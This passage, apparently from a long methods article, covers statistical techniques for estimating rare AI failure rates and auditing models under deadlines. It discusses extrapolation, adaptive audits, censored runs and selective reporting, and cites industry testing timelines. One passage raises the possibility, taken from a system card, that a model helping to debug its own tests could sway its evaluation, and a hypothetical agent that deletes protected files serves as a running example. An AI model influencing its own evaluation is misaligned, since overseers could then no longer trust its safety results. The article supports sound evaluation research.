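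Liu, Didier and colleagues sample from the original model instead of a separate proposal. Their method pauses at intervals, copies partly written answers that seem to be heading towards the rare event, and drops some of the others. The copies split the weight of the answer they came from, which keeps the estimate correct on average. The grader needs complete answers, so a team that stops halfway through a batch gets no estimate from it.

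### Extrapolating from raised failure rates

ALE, the method of Reichherzer and colleagues, uses two versions of a model from different stages of its safety training. From these it creates a series of test models in which the failure becomes steadily more common. The team measures the failure rate where it is high enough to count, then follows the trend back to the model it plans to release. The method assumes that the logarithm of the failure rate changes in a straight line:

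ln(rate in the released model) = ln(measured rate) − slope × distance

Suppose 10% of runs fail in a test model four steps from the released one, and the failure rate seems to fall tenfold with each step toward the released model. The forecast for the released model is then 1 in 100,000. If the rate really falls only eightfold per step, the true figure is 2.4 in 100,000. Forecasting across more steps magnifies small errors in the estimated drop per step, as well as the error from assuming that the drop is the same at every step.

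In *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, Pernice and Aranguri (2026) estimated the slope of the straight line by measuring several test models. They used it to distinguish harmful requests that the original model fulfilled at least once in 100,000 runs from those it never fulfilled. This took up to 30 times fewer runs than ordinary sampling. They say the straight line is an observed pattern that may not hold elsewhere.

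ALE measures the failure rate in only one test model. It calculates the slope from how the probability of each observed failure changes between neighbouring test models. With 1,024 graded runs per test model, 37 of 41 estimates were within a factor of three of a direct count, for failure rates as low as a few in 100,000. All the tests used one 8-billion-parameter model and short pieces of code.

The accuracy of the extrapolation depends heavily on the choice of test model. The line flattens as the failure rate approaches 100%, so a slope measured there is too shallow and the extrapolated rate is too high. When Reichherzer and colleagues measured one unit closer to that region, only 6 of 35 estimates stayed within a factor of three.

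A different kind of failure can also make the extrapolated estimate wrong. In the earlier example, nearly all the altered agent's deletions were to free space, so extrapolating from them would again give 1 in a million instead of 10 in a million. On the coding tasks where importance sampling missed most of the failures, extrapolation was usually much closer, but one estimate was still about eight times too low. In that case, training had suppressed the use of an unsafe function and encouraged a safe one. Every failure in the direct count used the safe function and failed only by mishandling an error, so the trend and the direct count may largely have measured different failures.

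ALE first runs a scan, without grading the answers, to find a suitable test model. A team that stops during the scan has no estimate, and on the short coding tasks the scan took over two thirds of all the runs. Once grading begins, the estimates gradually become more accurate. In a wider set of 49 targets, 35 estimates were within a factor of three after 64 graded runs, and 39 were after 256. By comparison, with 1,024 ordinary runs per target, 30 of the 49 would have had no failures to count.

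A team that may have to stop at any time should therefore start with ordinary runs in random order. These give an upper limit on the failure rate from the beginning, without assumptions about rarer failures, and show which failures are common enough to count directly. The team can then spend the remaining time on one of the other methods and report its estimate beside the upper limit. If 3,000 independent ordinary runs produce no failures and importance sampling gives a rate of 1 in a million, the ordinary runs support an upper limit of 1 in 1,000. The lower estimate depends on the proposal distribution having covered every important kind of failure.

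## Searching for failures and counting attempts

Random testing takes a long time to find a failure that occurs mainly in one unusual kind of situation. A tester who suspects where the weakness is can test there first and use each result to choose the next case. According to *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, developers often test this way with as few as 10 to 50 cases. This kind of adaptive audit can quickly prove that a failure exists, but it can't show how common failures are.

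Suppose two teams test the same coding agent and each sees 12 failures, the first team in 40 runs and the second in 400. Their hit rates are 30% and 3%, and the difference shows only that the first team was better at choosing cases where the agent fails. In ordinary use the agent might fail 1% of the time, or 0.1%. Weighting the results can't recover the rate in ordinary use, because neither team recorded how likely it was to choose each case.

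### Two hypotheses about one search

*Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* sets out two other statements, both about failure modes, that an auditor can test by searching, even if they change strategy and stop at will. A failure mode is a subgroup that makes up at least a chosen share of all inputs and on which the system's average score is below a chosen standard. In the paper's experiments, the share was 5% and the standard was 83% or 85% accuracy.

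The model's hypothesis is that no failure mode exists. To test it, the auditor names a large enough subgroup, draws a case from it at random, and bets that the system does worse there than the standard. With a standard of 85%, the auditor might bet that accuracy in the subgroup is only 60%. As in the earlier betting example, the auditor starts with $1:

- a wrong answer multiplies the money by 0.40/0.15, or about 2.67
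- a right answer multiplies it by 0.60/0.85, or about 0.71

If no failure mode exists, no choice of subgroups to bet on makes money on average, so the running total of money is an e-process. Six wrong answers in 14 cases would bring the total to about $22, above the $20 needed to reject the hypothesis that no failure mode exists.

A real auditor usually loses money at first, while looking for the weak spot. One version of the test divides the stake among many possible starting times, so early losses don't use up the money reserved for later bets. Another version replaces the fixed guess of 60% with an estimate from the results so far. In the experiments, a test combining both changes detected failure modes most often.

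The auditor's hypothesis is that, within a budget of m cases, the search will settle on subgroups that fall below the standard and stay with them. Evidence against this hypothesis comes from the cases after the first m, on which the auditor bets that accuracy is above the standard. If the auditor bets on 95% accuracy, each right answer multiplies the money by 1.12 and each wrong one divides it by three, so 27 right answers in a row would take it past $20, at which point the system passes this audit.

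The researchers prove that no test that is valid at every stopping time can usefully declare a pass before case m. Even if the results so far are clean, the search might still find a weak subgroup within its remaining budget. If a deadline stops an audit before case m, the audit can therefore end in a proven failure or no conclusion, but not a pass.

The two hypotheses can't both be true, because a search can't find a failure mode that doesn't exist. However, they can both be false:

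| Situation | Model's hypothesis | Auditor's hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| No failure mode exists | True | False |
| One exists and the search settles on it | False | True |
| One exists and the search misses it | False | False |

In the last situation, the system can pass the audit despite its weakness. The paper's main theorem gives a condition that rules this out. Whenever a failure mode exists, the search must eventually settle on subgroups below the standard. If it does, the two hypotheses become exact opposites as the budget grows without limit, so a pass then means that no failure mode exists. Several standard search methods meet this condition in theory, including random sampling with a flexible enough prediction model. But the theorem gives no budget at which a pass becomes trustworthy, and the search may need far more cases than a team can run.

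### Conclusions from 20 cases

The researchers first tested the method on 448 graduate-level science questions. They simulated the system's right and wrong answers, so they knew where it was weak. In some versions, its accuracy in chemistry was as low as 25%. An automated auditor read the questions, retrained a small prediction model after every result, and chose its next questions from those the model predicted the system would get wrong. The auditor could ask at most 250 questions, and the researchers repeated each audit 100 times.

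The adaptive auditor found the weakness much more often than two fixed strategies, one that sampled evenly across the known subject groups and one that followed a model trained beforehand on 30 questions. Both fixed strategies often missed the weakness, and the system then frequently passed. Those passes were statistically correct because the strategies had found nothing. When the system had no weakness, better auditors needed more questions to pass it, because it takes longer to rule out that a good search is about to succeed.

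An auditor that knew the weak group from the start could prove the failure with 15 to 25 questions. So few questions are enough only when the system performs far below the standard. Suppose the standard is 99% safe behaviour and the auditor already knows of a subgroup in which the agent fails 5% of the time. The evidence would reach 20 after about 70 cases on average, or about 770 if the subgroup's failure rate were 2%.

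The second experiment used real results from a system that extracts facts about patients' circumstances, such as their housing, from clinical notes. The system's output matched human readers' 88% of the time overall, but only 58% in its worst category. The auditor wasn't given the categories' accuracies, but it tended to sample the less accurate ones more often (the correlation between accuracy and sampling frequency was −0.84).

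Even when the statistics are sound, a pass formally shows only that at least one subgroup chosen after the budget met the standard, so the search had not settled permanently on failing ones. It also doesn't cover subgroups below the minimum size. Requests for help with a biological weapon make up far less than 5% of a chatbot's use, so the model could fail on all of them without having a failure mode in this sense. To cover such requests, the auditor would have to define the population more narrowly or choose a much smaller minimum size.

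The population also changes if the auditor writes the test cases instead of drawing them from real use. A failing subgroup may then be rarer in practice than in the audit. The researchers warn against claiming general robustness when the auditor is weak, and cite an earlier paper's concern that poorly designed testing can become "security theater".

### Attempts before the first failure

A prompt that produces a safe answer on the first attempt may produce an unsafe one on the fiftieth. *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (Davidov, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) measures a prompt's risk by the number of answers the model generates, up to and including the first unsafe one. If each answer is independently unsafe with the same probability p, this number averages 1/p. The measure still makes sense when attempts affect one another, as in a conversation.

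Most tests end before an unsafe answer appears. If a team stops at 10 answers and all are safe, it knows only that the first unsafe answer comes after attempt 10. Statisticians call such a result censored, and medical researchers have the same problem when a study ends while most patients are still alive. Leaving out the censored prompts makes the average wait for an unsafe answer look much too short. If every prompt has a 1% chance of an unsafe answer per attempt, the average wait is 100 attempts. With a limit of 10, about one prompt in ten produces an unsafe answer, and the average wait among those is 5.4 attempts.

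For each new prompt, Davidov and colleagues calculate a lower bound on the number of attempts needed to get an unsafe answer, rather than estimating the average. They aim for the bound to hold for at least 90% of prompts. They first train a model to predict from a prompt's text how soon an unsafe answer is likely. Because these predictions may be poor, they check them on a separate set of calibration prompts and adjust the bounds until an estimated 10% are too high.

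Checking a prompt means generating answers up to its predicted bound, which may be in the thousands. To stay within the budget, the method checks some calibration prompts fully and skips the others, choosing at random with known probabilities. Each checked prompt then gets a weight of 1/π, where π is its probability of being checked. Large weights make the result less reliable, so the method chooses the probabilities that

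minimise the average of 1/πᵢ, subject to Σ fᵢπᵢ ≤ B

where fᵢ is the number of answers needed to check prompt i and B is the total budget.

For example, suppose half the prompts need 10 answers each, half need 1,000, and the budget averages 100 answers per prompt. A simple rule would allow each prompt an expected 100 answers. It would check all the 10-answer prompts and 10% of the 1,000-answer prompts, giving the latter a weight of 10 and leaving almost half the budget unused. The optimised rule uses the remainder to check more of the 1,000-answer prompts, which raises the share checked to 19% and reduces their weight to 5.3.

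The guarantee holds for any language model and however poor the predictions are, but it includes an allowance for chance. With n calibration prompts, a largest weight of γ and a probability δ that the guarantee fails, coverage is at least

90% − √( (2γ² + 5)/n × ln(1/δ) )

With 20,000 calibration prompts and δ = 5%, the allowance is 9.5 percentage points when the largest weight is 5.3 and 17.5 points when it is 10. The formal guarantee in this example is therefore closer to 80% than to 90%, even under the optimised rule.

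Coverage in the experiments was much closer to the target. Davidov and colleagues generated about 30 million answers from a small Llama model, using 99,442 half-finished sentences designed to measure toxicity. The optimised method's coverage stayed near 90% at every budget they tried, and its bounds became higher, and so more informative, as the budget grew. The unadjusted predictions gave bounds that were lower than necessary. A simpler scheme, which set each prompt's limit at random regardless of the prompt, gave invalid bounds when the budget was small.

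These bounds assume that future prompts resemble the calibration prompts and that the grader is right. This experiment used an automatic toxicity classifier as the grader because people couldn't have read millions of answers. The 90% coverage is an average over all prompts. If 5% of prompts concerned weapons and the bound was wrong for all of them, overall coverage could still be 90% if the bound held for about 95% of the rest. For the same reason, a team can't select the prompts with the highest bounds and claim 90% coverage for that group.

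### Moving the budget during a conversation

Davidov and colleagues have to set each prompt's limit before seeing any answers, because a limit that depended on the answers would invalidate the adjustment. This can waste effort in long conversations, where the first few turns may show which conversations are worth testing further. Feldman and Romano's *How Many Iterations to Jailbreak?* (2026) introduced DAPRO, which moves the budget between conversations as they unfold.

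In general, such decisions need not bias the results if the team makes each one at random and records the probability. Suppose a team reviews every conversation after turn 5 and continues, at random, 80% of those that look risky and 20% of those that look harmless. An unsafe output on turn 8 then counts 1.25 times in a risky-looking conversation and five times in a harmless-looking one. If the team reviews the remaining conversations after turn 8 and continues a random half of them, an unsafe output on turn 10 of a harmless-looking conversation counts ten times, because the conversation had only a 10% chance of getting that far. If the team never continued harmless-looking conversations, it could not correct for late failures in them.

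Maor Lotan, Feldman and Romano (2026), in *How Efficient Is Your Agent?*, deal with tasks that arrive one after another. Their method, PROBE, predicts an upper bound on how many steps an agent will need to succeed, and updates its bounds after every task. For each task it checks the bound with probability π and otherwise skips the check. Let ρ be the predicted chance that the bound is too low, and let e be 1 if a check shows that it was too low and 0 if not. The update then uses

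- ρ if the method skipped the check
- ρ + (e − ρ)/π if it made the check

This is the same idea as correcting an earlier model's predictions with a random sample. For example, let the predicted chance that a bound is too low be ρ = 10% and the chance of running the task be π = 25%. The signal is then 0.1 if the task is skipped, −0.3 if it is run and the bound held, and 3.7 if it is run and the bound was too low. If bounds are really too low 20% of the time, the signal averages 0.2, so the method recovers the true rate even though the predicted rate was only half as high.

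Maor Lotan and colleagues tested PROBE on records of agents repairing software, retrieving medical documents and following instructions, with a target of 90% coverage. On the software and medical tasks, the raw predictions were too low too often. A simpler weighted method had coverage well above 90% because its bounds were higher than necessary, while PROBE had tighter bounds and coverage close to 90%. The proven guarantee is again looser than these results. If every task has at least a 10% chance of being checked, the allowance for random variation alone is about 25 percentage points after 1,000 tasks.

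The same method can count the steps before a policy violation instead of a success. But its guarantee holds on average over the whole stream of tasks, and Maor Lotan and colleagues say it should not be taken as a complete certificate of safety.

### Prompts that passed five times

Evaluators often run each prompt only a few times. A prompt that fails 2% of the time has a 90% chance of passing five runs, so many prompts that pass every run can still fail. Broadwater and Broadwater (2026), in *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, studied how to choose which of these prompts to run more times. They ran all 5,694 AIR-Bench prompts five times on two small models, and then 150 times in a separate experiment.

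| | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3n E4B |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe answers, 5 runs per prompt | 7.50% | 0.63% |
| Unsafe answers, 150 runs per prompt | 7.54% | 0.63% |
| Prompts with an unsafe answer, 5 runs | 771 | 84 |
| Prompts with an unsafe answer, 150 runs | 1,554 | 290 |

Thirty times as much testing hardly changed the overall failure rate, so a team that wants only the average can stop after five runs. Stopping then would have missed about half of the failing prompts that the longer testing found for Qwen and more than two thirds of those it found for Gemma, so a team that wants a list of dangerous prompts needs more runs.

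Broadwater and Broadwater used only the five-run results to train a model that predicts failures from each prompt's wording and meaning, then used it to rank the prompts that had passed all five runs. For Qwen, 40.8% of the top tenth failed at least once in the 150 runs, compared with 16.0% of all the ranked prompts. For Gemma, the figures were 7.1% and 3.8%. The top tenth contained 25% of the ranked prompts that failed for Qwen and 19% of those that failed for Gemma, while a random tenth would contain 10%. Choosing the prompts most similar in meaning to known failures did nearly as well.

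The gain is real but leaves most of the hidden failures unfound. It is also unclear whether running a few prompts many times is the best use of the budget. Testing Qwen's top tenth takes about 74,000 runs, two and a half times as many as the first pass. The same number would give every clean-looking prompt 15 more runs, in which a prompt that fails 5% of the time would have a 54% chance of failing at least once. Broadwater and Broadwater mainly compare their method with random selection at the same number of runs per prompt, which doesn't show which of these two plans would find more failures.

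Repeated runs also give the grader more chances to make a mistake. The automatic grader agreed with a human on 80% of 200 answers. If it wrongly flagged one safe answer in 1,000, a prompt that produced only safe answers would have a 14% chance of at least one flag in 150 runs. Some of the hidden failures may therefore be grading errors, so a person should check each failure before a team relies on it.

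### Splitting the budget between a sample and a search

A team that wants both an average and a good chance of finding failures can use part of its budget to test random cases and part to run a search. The order of the two parts determines which results the team has if testing stops early.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the coding agent fails 20% of the time when it is cleaning up after an error and 0.2% of the time otherwise. Clean-ups are 2% of all cases, so the overall failure rate is about 0.6%. The team plans 1,000 runs. For the first 50, its search does no better than random testing. By then it has identified clean-ups as the weak area, and it draws all its remaining cases from them.

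| Design | Chance of seeing a failure within 150 runs | Random runs by run 150 | Random runs by run 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All random | 59% | 150 | 600 |
| 500 random, then 500 search | 59% | 150 | 500 |
| 500 search, then 500 random | Over 99% | 0 | 100 |
| Alternating random and search | Over 99% | 75 | 300 |

Putting the search first finds the failure quickly but gives no estimate of the failure rate if testing stops before run 500. Putting the random sample first gives an early estimate but may not find the failure if testing stops early. Broadwater and Broadwater's design takes this second approach, covering every prompt before searching, and suits a team that is confident of finishing the first pass. Alternating gives useful results of both kinds almost from the start, but the average is less precise. By run 600, its standard error is 0.45 percentage points, compared with 0.32 if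 every run had been random.

Now suppose the team alternates and an outside deadline ends testing at run 400. It has 200 random runs, with one failure, and 200 search runs. After the first 50 search runs, it had written down a definition of the weak kind of case, and it drew the other 150 at random from cases fitting that definition. Those produced 30 failures. Pooling everything would give at least 31 failures in 400 runs, or nearly 8%, about 13 times the true rate. Kept apart, the results support these claims:

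| Claim | Evidence | What the team can say at run 400 |
|---|---|---|
| The agent can delete protected files | Any confirmed failure | Proven |
| How often it fails overall | The 200 random runs | About 0.5%, with a 95% upper limit of 2.35% |
| How often it fails when cleaning up after an error | The 150 later search runs | About 20%, with a 95% interval of 14% to 27% |
| There is no other weak kind of case | Neither part | Nothing |

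We can't tell from the random half whether the agent meets a 2% release limit, although the estimate is well below 2%. The 150 search runs give a valid rate for clean-ups only because the team fixed the definition first and then drew new cases. If the team had included the failures that led it to the definition, the rate would have been too high.

Combining the two halves also shows how much the weakness matters. If four of the 200 random cases were clean-ups after an error, such cases make up about 2% of the total, and a 20% failure rate in them adds about 0.4 percentage points to the overall rate. This estimate is uncertain mainly because four cases in 200 are compatible with a true share anywhere from 0.5% to 5%.

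If the search had found nothing by run 400, its result would depend on its budget. With a budget of 300 cases, the team would have reached only case 200 and could not yet claim even the limited kind of pass possible in an adaptive audit. Alternating makes it more likely that testing stops before the search reaches its budget, because the search takes twice as many runs to get there.

The team can use random results to guide the search, but it must not change the random list based on search results. If the search has already run a case when the random list reaches it, the team should count the first result for that case in the random half too. Skipping such cases would remove the most suspicious ones from the sample and make the agent look safer than it is.

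## Stopping because of a deadline

A release date can end an evaluation before it reaches its target precision or its planned number of cases. The effect on the results depends on who set the date, whether the results could change it, and which runs were unfinished when it arrived.

### How long testers get

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time it gave safety testers from months to days. The report relied on eight people familiar with the matter, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* compares the six months allowed for GPT-4 with less than a week for some later models. In The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, OpenAI said that automated tests had made the work more efficient, and Johannes Heidecke, who leads its safety systems,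 said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

Other published figures are more mixed. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by the blogger miclchen, collects the testing periods that developers and outside testers have disclosed. Miclchen used an AI model for the research and spot-checked its answers. The table shows a selection.

| Model | Outside tester | Access or testing time |
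|---|---|---|
| o1-preview (September 2024) | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5 (February 2025) | METR | 7 days |
| o3 and o4-mini (April 2025) | METR | 3 weeks |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | METR | 3 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | AISI | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | SecureBio | 8 days |

These periods are all much shorter than GPT-4's six months, but they haven't shortened steadily. METR had longer with GPT-5 than with o1-preview a year earlier. Many developers don't disclose a duration, so these periods may not be typical.

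Time pressure also affects how carefully a team works. Anthropic says in the Claude Opus 4.6 system card, in a section on "evaluation integrity under time pressure", that its staff used the model extensively to debug its own testing software, analyse the results and fix problems. A model with bad intentions could use that access to influence its own evaluation. Anthropic judged that Opus 4.6 did not pose a significant risk of this, partly because it had found no evidence of such intentions. It also warned that teams short of time may accept code changes they don't fully understand. The blogger thezvi objected in *Claude Opus 4.6* that a few days is not enough for outside testers, but thought proper testing would probably have supported the release.

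For the next version, Opus 4.7, Anthropic asked another of its models, Claude Mythos Preview, to review a near-final draft of the alignment assessment. According to allthings.how, the review noted that the team had worked under time pressure and had less evidence from internal use than for some earlier releases. Anthropic broadly agreed, and its agreement matters more than the review because a model's review of its own developer's work is weak evidence.

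### Three ways for testing to end

Some deadlines don't depend on the results. The developer may have announced the release date months ago, or a rival's launch may bring it forward. If testing stops at such a deadline, the cases ran in random order, and every run that started also finished, the estimate is still correct on average and an ordinary confidence interval is still valid.

A team may instead stop because the results look good. The reported failure rate will then tend to be too low, and an ordinary confidence interval will miss the true rate too often. A confidence sequence remains valid as long as the team based its decision to stop only on recorded results.

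Postponing a deadline because of bad results gives an agent another chance to pass, though the new date is easily mistaken for an ordinary deadline. Suppose an agent's true failure rate is 3%, and the developer will release it if it fails fewer than 2% of 200 runs. The agent has about a 15% chance of passing. If a bad result postpones the release, the team does another 200 runs. The total chance of passing rises to 18% if the team counts all 400 runs, and to 27% if it counts only the new ones.

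Postponing a release after a bad result is often the right decision, and may give the team time to fix the problem. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), Anthropic has postponed pre-training (the first and longest stage of training) for its next model from November 2026 to January 2027, and will wait longer if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety and security. A team that postpones its test dates in response to results needs confidence intervals that account for those changes.

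| | Date unrelated to the results | Stopped because results looked good | Postponed because results looked bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over shuffled cases | Correct on average | Tends to be too low | Tends to be too low |
| Ordinary 95% interval | Valid | Not valid | Not valid |
| Group-sequential interval | Valid with error spending | Valid only if the results crossed a planned boundary | Not valid |
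| Confidence sequence | Valid | Valid | Valid |
| Bayesian credible interval | Depends on the prior | Depends on the prior | Depends on the prior |
| Confirmed failure | Stands | Stands | Stands |

An outsider usually can't tell from a report which column applies. A developer can make this clear by publishing the planned end date before testing starts and explaining any change to it.

### Runs the deadline cuts off

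The first column of the table assumes that every run that started also finished. That is often false for agent evaluations, because long tasks are more likely to still be running at the deadline.

Suppose a team launches 100 agent tasks at about the same time. Sixty are short and fail 5% of the time, and 40 are long and fail 30% of the time. A complete evaluation should produce 3 + 12 = 15 failures, so the true rate is 15%. The deadline cuts off 30 of the long tasks, leaving results for 60 short tasks, with three failures, and ten long ones, also with three. The team sees 6 failures in 70 runs, or 8.6%, so the agent passes if the release limit is 10%.

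Shuffling the tasks would not have prevented this, because whether a task finished depended on its length, not its place in the list. More tasks would not have helped either. With 1,000 tasks in the same proportions, the ordinary 95% interval would run from about 7% to 11% and exclude the true rate.

The team can still say something certain about the 100 runs it launched. If F runs failed, U are unfinished and N is the total, the failure rate must be between

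F/N and (F + U)/N

The lower figure assumes that every unfinished run would have been safe, and the upper figure assumes that every one would have failed. Here they are 6% and 36% of 100 runs. The economist Charles Manski developed bounds of this kind for surveys and other data with missing answers. The gap between them always equals the share of unfinished runs, in this case 30 percentage points. A claim about similar tasks outside the file would also need a margin for random error at each end.

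Some unfinished runs already have a known outcome. An agent that has deleted a protected file has failed, whatever it does next. If this had happened in five of the 30 unfinished runs by the deadline, the bounds would narrow to 11% and 36%, though the upper bound falls only when runs finish safely.

The team can estimate the missing results from the ten long tasks that did finish if those ten were a random selection of the long tasks. Three of them failed, and assuming a 30% failure rate for all 40 gives the correct total of 15%. If the ten finished because they were the easiest, their failure rate is probably too low for the others. Ten runs also give an imprecise estimate. The 95% interval for 3 failures in 10 is 7% to 65%, so the overall rate could be anywhere from about 6% to 29% even if the rate for short tasks were known exactly.

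The usual ways of scoring unfinished runs can hide the problem. A capability benchmark may count a run that times out as unsolved, which is reasonable if speed is part of the skill. In a test for a dangerous ability, the same rule makes every timeout a safe result. In the example above, the failure rate would be recorded as 6%, which is only the lower bound.

*EverydayBench* (2026), a benchmark of 77 everyday digital tasks, excludes attempts interrupted by a timeout or technical fault and retries each task until one attempt finishes without interruption. This keeps technical faults from affecting the scores, but in a safety test it could also remove failures. Suppose half of an agent's attempts at a task are long, and long attempts fail 30% of the time while short ones fail 5% of the time. The true failure rate is then 17.5%. If 60% of the long attempts time out, regardless of whether they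 would have failed, retrying until one attempt finishes gives a measured failure rate of about 12%.

A limit set in advance, independently of the agent's behaviour, can still remove an unusual group of runs, as the deadline did in the example. *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) treats cut-offs at a fixed maximum number of steps as harmless because the limit is set in advance. It usefully separates these runs from those that end in malformed output, which suggests that the agent was struggling. With a step limit, the team can avoid the problem by narrowing its claim to failures within, say, the first 200 steps, because every run that reaches step 200 then has a known outcome.

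### Preventing unfinished runs

The most direct remedy is to finish every run already launched. If the longest task takes five days, the team stops launching tasks five days before the deadline. It shouldn't add extra short tasks from those last days to the same average, because that would again give short tasks too much weight, but it can use them to improve a separate estimate for short tasks.

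When the deadline is unknown, the team can divide the tasks into blocks with the same mix as the whole benchmark and report only complete blocks. In the example, each block would contain six short tasks and four long ones. If a short task takes one hour and a long one ten, the 70 finished runs used 160 hours of computing, excluding the runs that were cut off. A block takes 46 hours, so 160 hours would complete three blocks, with 18 short tasks and 12 long ones.

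The expected result is 4.5 failures in 30 runs, or 15%. The standard error is about 6 percentage points, so this estimate is imprecise but unbiased. The team has to leave the unfinished block out of the estimate regardless of its results, although a failure in that block still proves that the agent can fail.

A third option is to publish the bounds at the deadline, then narrow them by letting 10 of the 30 unfinished runs, chosen at random, continue. If three of the 10 fail, each represents three unfinished runs, so the estimate becomes (6 + 9)/100, or 15%. Continuing 10 runs takes a third of the computing time needed to finish all 30, and the estimate doesn't depend on which runs happened to be quick.

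Predictions could also stand in for the missing results. Shi and colleagues designed EarlyEval, which uses the correct answers and records of other agents' attempts to stop an agent's run once further steps are unlikely to change the result. Both sources are less helpful when a new model fails in a way that no earlier one did. The randomly chosen runs would show whether the predictions were reliable.

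### How much of an agent benchmark is enough

Two papers measured how often a partial agent evaluation leads to the same decision as the complete one. *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?* (Huang, 2026) replayed published results from completed benchmarks as if each evaluation had stopped early. The decision was whether one agent beat another by more than a required margin. *ParEvalLayer* (Huang and Shen, 2026) added more benchmarks and turned the method into a tool that returns one of four results: promote the new agent, reject it, continue testing, or abstain because the budget ran out without enough evidence.

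The tool returns "promote" or "reject" only if the results pass two checks. First, each group of tasks, such as those from one software project, must have roughly its proper share of the completed runs. Second, the tool resamples the observed differences between the two agents many times, and at least 95% of the resampled averages must fall on the same side of the required margin as the original average.

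Huang counted a partial evaluation as sufficient if it wrongly favoured either answer in at most 5% of the relevant comparisons, decided without proper coverage of the groups in at most 5%, and left at most 25% undecided. The next table shows the smallest share of tasks that met all three conditions.

| Benchmark | Any improvement | More than 5 points | More than 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld (using apps) | 15% | 15% | 15% |
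| OSWorld-Verified (controlling a desktop) | 20% | 20% | 30% |
| tau-bench (customer service) | 25% | 30% | 35% |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| SWE-bench Lite (repairing software) | More than 95% | 55% | 35% |

The tool rarely gave a wrong answer, but how often it gave any answer varied. With 25% of the tasks from SWE-bench Verified, it met the targets for error and coverage but left 94% of the comparisons undecided. Someone who looked only at its error rate would have thought that a quarter of the benchmark was enough.

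The coverage rule explains part of this. When Huang relaxed it by one task per group, SWE-bench Lite needed 75% of its tasks to detect any improvement, instead of more than 95%. A simple random sample almost never satisfies the rule. With 25% of the tasks from AppWorld, random selection missed at least one group's quota 99.96% of the time. That doesn't make random samples biased, because small shortfalls in some groups are a normal part of random error.

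Running cheap tasks first was a more serious mistake. On tau-bench, the cheapest 25% of tasks accounted for only 11.5% of the first agent's total cost, but never covered all the subject areas properly. When the required margin was 5 points, this order rejected the better agent in four of the five comparisons where it should have been promoted. There were only 12 comparisons in all, so the exact error rate is uncertain. A deadline can create the same order by accident, because the tasks that finish first are usually the short, cheap ones.

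Huang and Shen also tried cutting evaluations off by elapsed time, using results from Terminal-Bench, where agents work in a command-line window. After 95% of the time, 36% of the comparisons were still undecided. They say their method gives no guarantee for live use, where a team might check the results repeatedly and would need an interval designed for that. Their question is also easier than a safety team's in one respect, because a few dozen results can show a clear difference between two agents tested on the same tasks but can't show that a failure rate is below 2%.

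### Medical trials that stopped early for benefit

Medicine has much more experience of stopping trials because results look good. A monitoring committee may end a trial early if a drug seems so effective that it would be wrong to withhold it from the comparison group. In a 2010 paper in JAMA, Bassler, Briel and colleagues compared 91 such trials with 424 trials that addressed the same questions but had not stopped early.

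The trials that stopped early found larger benefits than the matching trials. Their relative risk (the risk with the treatment divided by the risk without it) was on average 0.71 times as high. For example, if the completed trials of a drug showed a 20% reduction in risk, a trial that stopped early would typically show a reduction of about 43%. For 39 of the 63 questions, the matching trials combined showed no significant benefit. Having a formal stopping rule made no clear difference to the exaggeration. It was greatest in trials with fewer than 500 events, such as deaths or strokes.

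Safety evaluations usually have far fewer events than that. At a failure rate of 2%, a team would need about 25,000 runs to see 500 failures.

Statisticians objected that the comparison makes early stopping look worse than it is, because selection affects both groups of trials. Suppose many identical trials test a drug that works. Each has an 80% chance of detecting the benefit if it runs to the end, and each has one interim check halfway through, with an O'Brien–Fleming boundary. About 21% of the trials stop at that check, and their estimates of the benefit are on average 70% too high. The other 79% continue because their early results were less impressive, and their estimates are on average 9% too low.

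The drug has the same effect in all of these trials, yet the two groups' estimates differ greatly. If a reviewer averages all the trials, weighting each by its size, the errors cancel out and the answer is correct. Part of the gap that Bassler and colleagues measured is therefore the expected result of sorting trials by how well they were going. However, the estimate from a single trial that stopped early is still likely to be too high, and the objection holds only if reviewers can see every trial, including those with disappointing results.

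### Choosing what to report

A deadline gives a developer an easy reason to leave tests out. The developer can drop an unfinished evaluation with bad results as incomplete, while reporting an equally unfinished one with good results as preliminary evidence.

Suppose a model fails 5% of the time on each of 20 evaluations, and the team has completed 60 runs of each. Any one evaluation has only about a 5% chance of showing no failures, but the chance that at least one of the 20 shows none is 61%. A report that included only that evaluation would be very misleading, even though its numbers would be correct.

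Omissions are hard to interpret even when nobody intended to mislead. The Decoder notes that OpenAI's safety report for o3-mini described how an older model, GPT-4o, performed on a biological task after extra training, but gave no such result for newer ones. A reader can't tell whether the newer models did badly, did well or were never tested. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, handled a similar gap more clearly. It received early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 less than two weeks before the release and expected the experiments it needed to take a significant amount of time. It declined to give a formal assessment, and Anthropic published that decision in the system card.

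Medical researchers limit selective reporting by registering a trial's main outcome and planned size before it begins. A safety team could likewise register its list of evaluations, the shuffled order of the cases, the grading rules and the planned end date. Huang and Shen also recommend choosing the required margin, the error targets and the acceptable share of undecided comparisons in advance. The team can register the test questions without publishing them by giving an auditor a hash of the file, which is a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, and revealing the file later.

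A developer could still run the evaluations on an earlier version of the model, then register an order that puts those with the worst results last. An auditor can prevent this within each evaluation by choosing the random seed for the shuffle after the developer has filed the list of cases. The order of the evaluations needs a different safeguard, because a sensible team ranks them by their value to the decision, using the developer's own estimates of probability and loss.

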